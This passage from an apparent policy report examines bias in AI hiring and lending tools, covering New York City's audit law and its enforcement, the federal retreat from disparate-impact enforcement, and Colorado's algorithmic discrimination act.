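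Most participants were not experienced recruiters, although hiring experience did not seem to make a difference. A bigger limitation is that the four main candidates were equally qualified, so participants could follow the AI without choosing a weaker one. Someone with four minutes and no strong preference might reasonably use its advice as a tie-breaker. The experiment cannot show whether a recruiter would reject a clearly better candidate on the AI's advice. Still, many real decisions are between similar candidates, and a small bias is most likely to change those decisions.

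A reviewer checking one application at a time is unlikely to notice that a model favours one group by 2 or 3 points, particularly if its explanations sound sensible. People seem to rely less on recommendations they recognise as biased, according to Wilson and colleagues' account of *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an earlier experiment with German and Turkish applicants. But to recognise a small bias, reviewers would need figures comparing many decisions across groups.

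Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that requiring a human in the loop does not solve this problem. It still supports keeping people in the process, because they can be held accountable and can adapt to unusual cases. Having reviewers make their own choice before they see the AI's might help, since participants treated the groups about equally when they had no AI advice, but it would also use up much of the time the software is supposed to save.

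### From invented applicants to real ones

These experiments cannot show how many real applicants have lost jobs because of a language model. That number depends on which models employers use, what prompts and thresholds they set, who applies, and what recruiters do with the results.

Paired experiments also miss much of what the law calls disparate impact, because both CVs in a pair have the same qualifications. Suppose a model ignores names but rejects everyone with a gap in their work history and passes everyone else. If 40% of minority applicants have a gap, compared with 20% of majority applicants, the model passes 60% of the minority and 80% of the majority, an impact ratio of 0.75. A paired experiment would find no bias, because either both CVs in a pair would have a gap or neither would.

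Tests on real applications are rare. *Computer says 'no'* (2023) describes one by Pisanelli in 2022. Screening with a simple language model cut the gap between men and women in interview invitations by almost two-thirds compared with human recruiters. This suggests that a biased model may still be less biased than a recruiter, but the test concerned sex, not race, and predates the models discussed here. An employer could run a similar test today by sending a random half of its applications to a model and the rest to recruiters, then comparing interviews and job offers by race. Few employers have much reason to publish the results, since evidence of bias could help a rejected applicant sue them.

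## New York City's audit and disclosure laws

Since 5 July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain hiring and promotion software unless an independent auditor has tested it for racial and sex bias within the past year and a summary of the results is public. The city was the first jurisdiction to require such audits for commercial hiring software. Local Law 35 requires city agencies to report the algorithms they use. Both laws rely heavily on employers and agencies to disclose the software they use.

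### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers private employers, employment agencies and city bodies that use an "automated employment decision tool". This means software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and wrote the rules for it. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), software counts as such a tool under those rules only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

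An employer with such a tool must commission an audit every year, post the summary on its website and tell applicants about the tool. The notice must go out at least 10 business days before the employer uses the tool, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, and must name the qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. The right to opt out that DLA Piper describes is weak, because for most people opting out means not applying. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that applicants can ask for a different process, but employers need not provide one unless another law requires it, for instance because of a disability.

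Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advert or one applicant. If it means one tool, an employer could owe at most $547,500 a year. Applicants cannot sue under the law themselves.

### Reading an audit

The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Suppose a retailer's software sorts 9,950 applicants, with these results:

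| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 3,000 | 660 | 22% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 1,900 | 418 | 22% | 1.00 |
| White men | 3,000 | 600 | 20% | 0.91 |
| Black men | 1,900 | 304 | 16% | 0.73 |
| Native American applicants | 150 | 15 | 10% | omitted |

Black men's ratio is 0.73 against the 22% rate for white and Black women, below the four-fifths rule of thumb. A comparison by race alone would have given Black applicants a ratio of 0.90, and one by sex alone would have given men about 0.84. The requirement to report combinations of race and sex is therefore a strength of the law, since some language models have penalised Black men in a way that a race-only test would barely detect.

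The Native American ratio would be 0.45, but the rules allow the auditor to omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, on the grounds that small numbers give unreliable ratios. That reasoning doesn't always hold. If these 150 people had advanced at the overall rate of 20%, 30 would have been selected, and chance alone would reduce that to 15 or fewer only about one time in a thousand. In the real audits that Wright and colleagues collected, employers had omitted 20% of the impact ratios for this reason, most of them for Indigenous groups.

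Some tools score applicants without selecting anyone. For these, the rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. This can make the disparity look much smaller than it is in the employer's decisions, because the ratio between the groups' shares falls as the cutoff rises. If two equally large groups have bell-curve scores with averages a quarter of a standard deviation apart, the ratio at the median is 0.82. It falls to 0.63 if the employer interviews only people who score as high as the top 10% of the higher-scoring group.

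The data may also not represent the employer's own applicants well, because employers that use the same vendor's model can pool their records, as long as each contributes its own. Auditors can also leave out some historical data, such as particular periods, if they disclose the choice. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that under the rules, auditors largely decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

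### What the law leaves out

Local Law 144 sets no passing score for audits. It allows an employer whose audit shows an impact ratio of 0.3 for Black applicants to post the result and keep using the software. Other discrimination laws still apply, so the posted audit may help a rejected applicant sue.

The audit does not cover age or disability. The largest group of people suing Workday is applicants aged 40 or over, and a New York audit of the same software would not check for age bias.

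Perhaps the law's most important weakness is that employers decide for themselves whether it covers their software. Suppose two companies buy the same program for scoring CVs. One interviews the 50 applicants with the highest scores. The other tells recruiters to give the score the same weight as experience and references. Only the first company needs an audit, although a biased score could keep applicants from getting interviews at both. Nobody reviews the second company's account of how its recruiters use the score. The vendor, which built the model and usually holds the data an auditor would want, has no duties under the law.

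### A search of 391 employers' websites

Wright and colleagues tested compliance by having 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices as job seekers might. The researchers picked employers at random from a list mainly of companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates, plus large internship providers. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed.

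Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice, and only 11 had posted both. Even among the 267 with openings in New York at the time, only 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

Wright and colleagues argue that nobody can know how many of the roughly 95% of employers for which students found no audit were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use hiring software, or may have decided that its software falls outside the law's definition. It may also have commissioned an audit and kept it private, or posted it where a student could not find it in half an hour. Some employers may have sent notices only to people who applied, which the students did not do. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count only the employers that have complied. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers'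 emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

In the audits that employers published, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But people in the auditing industry, interviewed for a companion study, said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market violate that rule. They also said that some clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish the results. The interviewees were giving their impressions of tools, which can't be compared directly with a count of ratios. The 386 ratios came from 13 distinct reports, and the nine low ones could all belong to one report or be spread over nine.

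Still, selective publication is a plausible explanation. Suppose the law covers 100 employers, each using one tool, and half of the tools have a ratio below 0.8. If 30% of the employers with good results publish their audits and 4% of those with bad results do, the public will see 15 good audits and two bad ones. Wright and colleagues found one employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8, though it may simply have stopped using the tool in New York. A lawyer might well advise a client that risking a city fine is safer than publishing evidence a plaintiff could use.

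### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

The New York State Comptroller, an elected official who audits public bodies, examined DCWP's first two years of enforcement, up to June 2025, and called it "ineffective" in an audit published that December.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received only two about hiring tools in those two years, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

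The small number of complaints probably has less to do with misdirected calls than with applicants rarely knowing they have grounds to complain. Someone who receives no notice cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or had no tool to disclose. Even if the hotline had misdirected three-quarters of all genuine complaints, the two recorded would imply only about eight attempts, in a city with millions of workers.

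DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies posted the results. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook for its reviews or consulted the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, which had agreed to give it technical help.

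Nobody has ruled on the 17 possible violations, so they are better evidence about DCWP's reviews than about the companies. DCWP had also taken the 32 companies from Cornell and American Civil Liberties Union lists of companies that had published audits, so neither review looked at employers that had published nothing, where the worst violations would probably be.

In its reply, DCWP said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources meant it mainly responded to complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to route complaints properly, train staff and consult the technology office. But it declined to research why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate fully the possible violations the Comptroller had identified. The lack of evidence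 DCWP cited is weak support for its claim about compliance, because the department relies mainly on complaints to find violations.

Wright and colleagues write that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller's audit, as Timko and Schmidt summarise it, found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that DCWP rarely uses it. DCWP needs no special power to read a public website, but finding a tool that an employer has not disclosed would be much harder without access to the employer's records.

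The department is now led by Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), he has more money and staff and a new division for research and analytics, and his early priorities include algorithmic decisions. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In a speech around the start of October 2026, Levine emphasized enforcing existing laws against AI companies, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. His other priorities include pricing and subscriptions. It is not clear that any employer has yet paid a fine under Local Law 144.

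### The city's register of its own algorithms

Local Law 35 requires New York City agencies to report every year each tool that analyses data with AI or similar methods, helps make decisions, and materially affects the public's rights, benefits or safety. The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) lists 86 tools for 2025, up from 55 the year before and 31 in 2022.

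The entries can be informative. The child welfare agency, for example, uses a model to choose about 3,000 of its roughly 50,000 annual investigations for an extra quality check. The model ranks cases by the predicted likelihood that investigators will substantiate an allegation of physical or sexual abuse within 24 months. The entry describes the training data, about 815,000 records from 2012 to 2022, and states that the model uses a family's past contact with the child welfare system. That history could be a proxy for race if the agency has investigated some communities more readily than others. The entry includes no error rates by race, so the public cannot tell from it whether the model treats families equally.

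Of the 58 agencies that took part, 39 reported no tools. They may have had none, or they may have read the definition narrowly, and the same uncertainty applies to employers that post no audit. The register's growth is just as hard to interpret, because agencies may be using more tools or reporting more of those they already had. Government Technology reports that the city council has described compliance with the law as inconsistent.

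In 2023 the Comptroller criticised the city's "incomplete and ad hoc" approach to governing its own AI. A follow-up on 27 August 2026 found that the city had only partly carried out each of the three earlier recommendations, Smart Cities Dive reports. The city still had no complete inventory and relied on agencies to report their own tools, and some of its risk assessments were voluntary, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The technology office replied, correctly, that its latest register contained a record number of tools, but a growing register can still omit many tools.

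The council had already legislated for a stronger check in November 2025, when it passed a package of bills creating an office to audit agencies' AI tools, investigate public complaints and take over Local Law 35 (New York City Council, 2025). The office was due by June 2026. City Hall said that summer that the budget included six posts for it, but had announced little else about its work. The office will oversee city agencies, so it would not fix the problem with private employers. A bill introduced in May 2026 would create a separate AI office inside DCWP to take complaints about issues such as hiring and housing.

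### Disclosure without anyone checking

Local Law 144 is supposed to work by putting pressure on employers. Applicants who see bad audit results can apply elsewhere, and employers who expect to publish bad results can buy fairer software. Applicants seem unlikely to use the audits this way. The students in Wright and colleagues' study were trained in what to look for and still found the search slow and frustrating. None of the published audits explained the figures well enough to guide a job seeker. Even an applicant who understood them would not know whether the employer's recruiters were more biased than its software, because nobody has to audit recruiters.

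Employers face real pressure, but some of it discourages them from complying. An employer that publishes a low ratio risks a lawsuit, while one that decides the law doesn't apply to it is unlikely to be checked. The employers most likely to comply are therefore those with good results. DLA Piper suggests that companies consider having outside lawyers review their existing audits under legal privilege. Such a review can help companies fix defects, but privilege also keeps the findings from plaintiffs, much as it kept Workday's bias tests from Derek Mobley's lawyers.

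Wright and colleagues propose taking most of the discretion away from employers. The law would cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it, and employers would have to file audits in a standard format in one public repository. DCWP could then see which employers had filed, but it would still have to find out which others had bought such software. Wright and colleagues also suggest a minimum impact ratio, though they admit that any particular figure would be arbitrary.

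They nevertheless defend the law as a first step. It created a market for auditors and made some employers measure and discuss what their software does. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs, although that reduces discrimination only if its recruiters are less biased than the software was. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) uses the law as an example to show how an audit could proceed. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software they built at the audit firm Eticas to run the tests the law requires, and draw lessons for other cities and states. They and the firm have a commercial interest in more audit laws, but a city that wanted to require audits today would find people who know how to do them.

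Other states have taken different approaches. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York's but requires only notices. But courts there may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. This gives employers a reason to test their software that they don't have under New York's law, because a good result, or an honest attempt to fix a bad one, might help them in court.

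## The US government's withdrawal of the disparate-impact test, 2025 to 2026

In most of the United States, the disparate-impact test determines whether a low impact ratio is unlawful, a question New York's audit law leaves open. Under the test, a company must justify a practice that harms a protected group, whatever the company intended. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the test as far as the law allows. Because much of the test comes from Congress and the courts, the agencies have been able to stop using it but not to abolish it.

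### What the test could do: SafeRent and Earnest

Mary Louis and other Massachusetts renters sued SafeRent because its screening software ignored the subsidy that pays most of a voucher holder's rent. They also objected to its use of credit scores, as Chien, Zink and Chen (2025) describe in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*. The renters argued that Black and Hispanic people are more likely to have poor credit histories, so a tenant score based partly on credit scores puts them at a disadvantage when they apply for housing. In 2024 SafeRent agreed to pay $2.28 million and to change how its software handles applicants with federal or state vouchers.

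In July 2025 the attorney general of Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. Her office alleged that Earnest's lending model used the average default rate among former students of an applicant's college, and that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be refused or to get worse terms. Two graduates with the same income and payment history could therefore get different decisions because of whether other people from their colleges had repaid their loans. Earnest agreed to set up formal oversight of its models and to test them for unfair results.

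Each settlement changed how a company would treat future applicants, and neither required proof that anyone wanted to harm a minority. Private renters brought one case and a state official brought the other, so neither depended on a federal agency. Neither settlement is a finding of discrimination, because no court ruled on the evidence and companies often settle to avoid the cost of a trial.

### How federal agencies withdrew

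Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on 23 April 2025. Its text, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), directs every agency to give low priority to enforcing any law to the extent that it covers disparate impact. The attorney general and the head of the EEOC, the job discrimination agency, had 45 days to review pending cases. Agencies had 90 days to review court orders they had already won on disparate-impact grounds. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, in *Trump's Executive Order*, describes this as pressure on agencies to ask courts to lift those orders.

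On 10 December 2025 the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which covers programmes that receive federal money. The department's grants go to police forces and courts, among others, so the old rules could in principle have applied to facial recognition searches or risk scores. The change took effect the same day, and the department did not invite public comment, citing an exception for rules about grants.

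The department argued that Title VI itself bans only intentional discrimination, as the Supreme Court had confirmed in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001). That ruling also stopped private individuals from suing under the disparate-impact regulations, so only federal agencies could enforce them. Once an agency repeals its regulation, nobody can bring a Title VI claim against the organisations it funds over unintended effects.

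The immediate loss of enforcement may be small. The Justice Department made about 21,600 awards over four years but conducted just over 100 Title VI investigations and compliance reviews over five years, and it doesn't know how many concerned disparate impact alone. It called its enforcement of these regulations since 2001 "minimal and sporadic". The threat of an investigation may still have influenced organisations that it never investigated. The Departments of Transportation, Commerce and Education have made the same change to their rules, and the health department followed in July 2026.

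The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published its final rule on lending, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), on 22 April 2026, and it took effect on 21 July. Since 1977 Regulation B had recognised an "effects test", based on congressional reports that cited *Griggs*, the Duke Power case, as a guide. The bureau now reads the Act as covering only intentional discrimination, because its text, unlike that of some other civil rights laws, does not refer to effects. The bureau received about 64,500 comments and adopted the rule as proposed.

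The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the change, quotes the new official commentary in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. Under this commentary, a neutral criterion that acts as a proxy for race is now unlawful only if the lender designed or applied it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of a protected trait. A lender that used college default rates only to improve its predictions would probably not break this rule, even if it refused far more Black applicants as a result.

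Two fair housing and lending non-profits and two consultancies sued the CFPB on 27 May 2026, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026). They argue that the rule conflicts with the statute, that the bureau did not follow required procedures, and that its acting director was not validly appointed. The case is before Judge Beryl Howell in Washington, Consumer Finance Monitor reports. The plaintiffs did not seek a temporary order, so the lawsuit did not delay the rule.

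The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact. The CFPB is right that the statute does not mention effects, but a Senate committee wrote in 1976 that courts were free to consider the effects of a lender's practices. Judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so the CFPB's new interpretation does not bind them.

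In employment, an internal EEOC memo of September 2025 told staff to close pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of that month, though complainants could still sue on their own. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called the EEOC's hiring guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, unconstitutional. *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026) quotes the office's view that the test properly covers only practices that "reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". Three days later the office concluded that the credit law creates no disparate-impact liability. In housing, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation.

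### What the agencies cannot repeal

An agency can drop its own cases and rewrite its own regulations, but it can't change a statute or overrule a court. How much of the test survives under each law therefore depends on whether the ban on discriminatory effects came from a statute, a court ruling or a regulation.

| Law | Source of the ban on discriminatory effects | What the federal government has done | Who can still sue over effects |
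|---|---|---|---|
| Title VI (federally funded programmes) | Agency regulations | Several departments have repealed theirs | Nobody, where the regulation is gone |
| Title VII (jobs) | Statute, since 1991 | EEOC told staff to close complaints; Justice Department attacked the guidelines | Workers and job applicants |
| Fair Housing Act | Supreme Court's reading of the statute, confirmed in 2015 | HUD proposed repealing its regulation | Renters, buyers and mortgage applicants |
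| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Regulation, based on congressional reports | CFPB removed the effects test | Borrowers, if a court rejects the CFPB's reading |
| State laws | Varies by state | Trump told the attorney general to look for grounds to override them | State officials, and private plaintiffs in some states |

Derek Mobley's race claim against Workday can continue because it rests on Title VII. A renter could still bring a case like the one against SafeRent, and a state attorney general could still pursue a lender like Earnest under state law. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes on credit discrimination. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there. In May 2026, Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair housing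 law.

Private plaintiffs and states can only partly replace federal agencies. An agency can demand a company's records before deciding whether to bring a case, whereas a rejected applicant usually has to sue first and persuade a judge to let the case proceed. State attorneys general can also demand records, but each protects only the people of one state.

### Does the test push companies towards racial balancing?

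The administration mainly argues that the disparate-impact test encourages organisations to consider race. According to the executive order, a difference in outcomes creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination, so businesses protect themselves by racial balancing, which means selecting people to equalise outcomes across racial groups. The Justice Department adds that an organisation may not know it has a disparity until it investigates, so the rule leads it to examine its results by race and then adjust them.

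Companies do have an incentive to balance by race. If a retailer's software advances 20% of majority applicants and 12% of minority applicants, showing that the software identifies good workers could take a long study and expert witnesses. Quietly advancing extra minority applicants would be much cheaper. But this would be disparate treatment, which is also illegal. The order also exaggerates the legal risk that might tempt a company to try it, because showing a disparity is only the first of the claim's three steps, and the employer can still win. The order gives no figures on how often companies balance by race.

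Defenders of the test reply that with software there may be no intent to prove. SafeRent's software is not known to have contained any rule about race, and the hospital cost score that understated Black patients' needs did not use race at all. In other cases, intent is easy to see. The EEOC alleged that the hiring software of iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, rejected women over 55 and men over 60. Such a rule is disparate treatment, which remains unlawful without the test.

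The Justice Department answers that unequal outcomes can still serve as evidence of intent, and it has kept a rule that recipients of its grants should have racial data available. Both would help against a company that is hiding its motive, but would do little against a developer who never considered how a formula would treat voucher holders. Cases where researchers have traced the cause of a disparity suggest that such oversights are common.

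### Whether a company may correct the gap

Banks and colleagues regard the Supreme Court as a more lasting threat to the disparate-impact test than the Trump administration. They point out that a model can produce unequal outcomes, even through proxies, without anyone considering race, but that a person who tries to reduce the gap does consider it. A court committed to a colour-blind Constitution could therefore allow the disparity and still prohibit efforts to reduce it.

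The Supreme Court ruled against one such correction in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven had refused to promote anyone on the basis of a fire department exam after white candidates outscored Black ones, because it feared a disparate-impact claim. A group of white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued the city for disparate treatment and won. In a concurrence, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that disparate-impact law puts "a racial thumb on the scales", and he predicted a "war" between it and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

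*Louisiana v. Callais* (April 2026) brought that conflict closer. The Supreme Court narrowed the circumstances in which the Voting Rights Act requires a state to draw an additional Black-majority district, and told courts to focus on evidence of present-day intentional discrimination. Congress had amended the Act in 1982 to expressly cover discriminatory results. Banks and colleagues argue that if such a clear instruction could not justify considering race, the weaker basis for disparate impact in other laws may not either.

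Suppose an employer finds that its screening model favours white applicants. It could retrain the model on reweighted data, as Amsterdam did with its welfare model, or switch to a slightly less accurate one with a smaller racial gap. Banks and colleagues think a court following *Ricci* could treat either change as racial discrimination. Black applicants could then sue the employer if it kept the model, and white applicants could sue if it changed it.

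This prediction is open to doubt. *Callais* concerned electoral districts and did not change Title VII or housing law. *Ricci* may apply only to an employer that discards a test after people have taken it, since many of the firefighters had studied for months. A company that compares several models before using any of them has not taken a result away from anyone. Legal scholars also disagree about whether adjusting a model to reduce a racial gap classifies people by race. Still, a cautious company might decide it is safer not to measure the gap.

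### Are algorithms harder to challenge than people?

Kim and Eisler (2026) disagree with the many scholars who think existing civil rights law is inadequate for algorithms. In *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, they argue that disparate-impact law suits algorithms better than the human decisions it was written for. An algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone, and investigators can rerun it with altered inputs. It is also a single process, whereas a manager's decision may mix company policy, personal prejudice and mood.

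*Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011) shows how hard it can be to challenge human decisions. Women who worked for Walmart tried to sue together over discrimination, but managers across the company had made the decisions at their own discretion. The Supreme Court held that the women had not identified a common way in which managers used that discretion. In the Workday case, by contrast, the judge called the AI recommendation system a "unified policy" when she gave preliminary permission for the age claims to proceed together.

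Kim and Eisler argue that algorithms also make the later steps of a claim easier for the claimant. The company has to defend particular inputs and weights instead of a manager's instinct, and the claimant can propose removing an input and measure what changes. They think an opaque model is mainly a problem for the company, because the claimant needs only its outputs to show a disparity, while the company has to explain why a model it doesn't understand is necessary for the job.

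Their argument applies better to a single scoring formula than to much of the software now in use. Employers can set up the same product differently, as Workday says its customers do, and a language model's preferences can change with the task. Someone who measures a disparity at one employer may therefore learn little about another.

Kim and Eisler accept that no wave of successful lawsuits has followed. They blame the same lack of information that makes it hard for rejected job applicants to sue. The essay proposes three remedies:

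- Courts would let testers challenge algorithms by sending in invented applications, as they already allow in housing.
- Employers, lenders and landlords would have to report their algorithms' outcomes by protected group.
- Regulators would gain a right to see aggregate results without seeing the source code.

Testers could start testing without a change to discrimination law. But if they sent pairs of applications with equal qualifications, they would miss much disparate impact, as the paired-CV experiments do. Reporting and inspection could reveal more of it, but only if the government wanted to look for it.

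### What stays difficult even with the test

Chien and colleagues examined 15 US enforcement actions over alleged algorithmic discrimination, including lawsuits, regulators' cases and complaints to regulators. At least six had ended in settlements by May 2025. The list is incomplete because agencies and courts keep separate records and publish only some of them, but it shows obstacles that would remain even if every federal agency resumed enforcement.

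Companies often don't know the race of the people they assess. When the insurer Allstate settled a case in 2007 over allegedly discriminatory premiums, it had no information on its policyholders' race, so nobody could notify the potential victims directly. Credit law generally forbids lenders from considering race, so they may have no record of it either.

Investigators can estimate race from names and addresses. A common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts with the racial mix of people who share a surname and adjusts it for where the person lives:

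P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 40% are white, and a white person is three times as likely as a Black person to live in the applicant's area. The weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for Black and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for white, so the applicant's estimated chance of being Black is 0.6 divided by 1.8, or 33%.

Wrong guesses about applicants' race can hide a disparity. Suppose a lender approves 50% of 1,000 Black applicants and 70% of 1,000 white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.71. If the method for guessing race puts a random 20% of each group in the other, the measured rates become 54% and 66%, and the ratio rises to 0.82, enough to pass the four-fifths rule. Errors that are not random can also exaggerate a gap, for instance when the method works better in segregated neighbourhoods.

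Access to records is another obstacle. Agencies and courts can order a company to hand over its data, but the company may have kept poor records or withhold some. Mortgages are an exception because federal law requires lenders to report data on their lending. Borrowers who accused Navy Federal Credit Union of racial discrimination in 2023 could cite official research based on those public figures. Access to data can also help clear a company. After customers complained that the Apple Card discriminated against women, New York's financial regulator analysed the lending data and found no unlawful discrimination.

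The third step of a claim, showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists, may demand the most technical work. Models with almost the same accuracy can work differently and produce different disparities, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. An investigator looking for a less discriminatory model trains many versions with different inputs and settings, discards those that are clearly less accurate, and compares the impact ratios of the rest. According to Chien and colleagues, nobody has an efficient way to do this. Training a single model with a fairness requirement can reduce its accuracy, while searching through many models takes a lot of computing and may still miss the best one.

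The search can also seem to succeed when it hasn't. Suppose 40 models are equally accurate and all have a true impact ratio of 0.75, but each measurement has a standard error of 0.04. If those errors are independent, the best-looking model will typically have a measured ratio of about 0.84 by luck alone. The investigator therefore has to test that model again on new data, which a claimant may not have.

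A less discriminatory model that is just as accurate may not exist. Duke Power's tests excluded Black workers and had not been shown to identify good workers, so dropping the tests would not necessarily have made hiring less accurate. Banks and colleagues point out that a modern model may predict well partly because it detects real inequalities associated with race, so the racial gap could grow as the model improves. They also cite public policy research which found that disparities can be reduced with almost no loss of accuracy, so whether a better model exists probably varies by system. Even if a claimant finds one, the company may argue that replacing its own model to narrow a racial gap would expose it to a claim like the one New Haven lost.

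## Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, repealed before it took effect

A disparate-impact claim can start only after a practice has harmed people and someone has obtained records that show it. In May 2024, Colorado passed a law that would have made companies check their own AI systems for discrimination, whether or not anyone had complained. The legislature postponed the law once, then replaced it in May 2026, about seven weeks before companies were due to comply. The replacement gives people more information about decisions that software influenced, but it does not require companies to prevent discrimination or look for it.

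### One lender under the 2024 act

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of a protected trait, so it covered both disparate treatment and disparate impact. It applied to AI that was a substantial factor in decisions about Colorado residents' education, jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. It required vendors and deployers to use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of such discrimination.

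Suppose a car-loan company with 120 staff, which is not a bank, buys a model that scores applications partly on how often borrowers in the applicant's postcode have defaulted. (The act treated banks as compliant if their regulators had equally strict rules on AI.) Under the act, the vendor would have had to tell the lender what kinds of data it used to train the model, what limitations it knew of, and how it tested for discrimination and tried to reduce it. The vendor would also have had to publish a summary of how it manages the risk of discrimination.

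The lender then needs a risk management programme, which can follow a framework from NIST, the agency that tests face recognition software. It must also complete an impact assessment, a written analysis of what the system is for, what data it uses, how well it performs and whether it poses a foreseeable risk of discrimination. The lender must repeat this assessment every year and after any major change to the model, and check at least once a year that the model is not causing discrimination.

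The law would have required a lender to tell applicants before the decision that AI would play a part in it. If the lender refused a loan, it would have had to give its main reasons, explain how much the model contributed, and describe the data and where they came from. The applicant would have been able to correct errors and appeal, to a human reviewer if technically feasible.

Now suppose the yearly check shows that the lender approves 70% of white applicants and 49% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.7. If the lender concludes that the model has caused algorithmic discrimination, it has 90 days to notify the state attorney general. If it also sends the vendor a credible report, the vendor has 90 days to notify the attorney general and every other customer it knows of. The vendor's duty to notify might have been the act's most useful provision, because one lender's discovery could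 have protected applicants at other lenders.

However, the lender could have avoided reporting the gap, because only an "unlawful" impact counted. It could have decided that the postcode data predicted defaults well enough to justify the gap. The removal of the effects test from federal lending rules in 2026 would have given it another argument that the gap was lawful. The act also set no minimum impact ratio and did not specify how to measure a disparity. The attorney general could demand to see the assessment, but the public could not. New York City, by contrast, makes employers publish a summary of their audits.

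If the lender had fewer than 50 staff, it could have skipped the risk programme, the assessments and the yearly check, provided it did not train the model on its own data, used the model as the vendor intended, and made any comparable assessment from the vendor available to consumers. It would still have owed applicants reasonable care, notices, explanations and appeals, and would have had to report any discrimination it discovered.

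### Two years of doubts

Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations on 17 May 2024. In a letter to legislators, he urged them to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI* (Forman, Glasser and Shah). The following month Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, announced that they wanted to revise it.

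xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), from the Grok developer's lawsuit against the act, gives the fullest account of what followed. xAI had an interest in showing that even Colorado's leaders disliked the law, but it cites their public letters and statements. A year after the signing, the legislature had not amended the act, and in May 2025 Polis, Weiser and others asked for a delay until January 2027. In August Weiser called the act "really problematic". Polis convened a special session that month, partly to fix it, but legislators only moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

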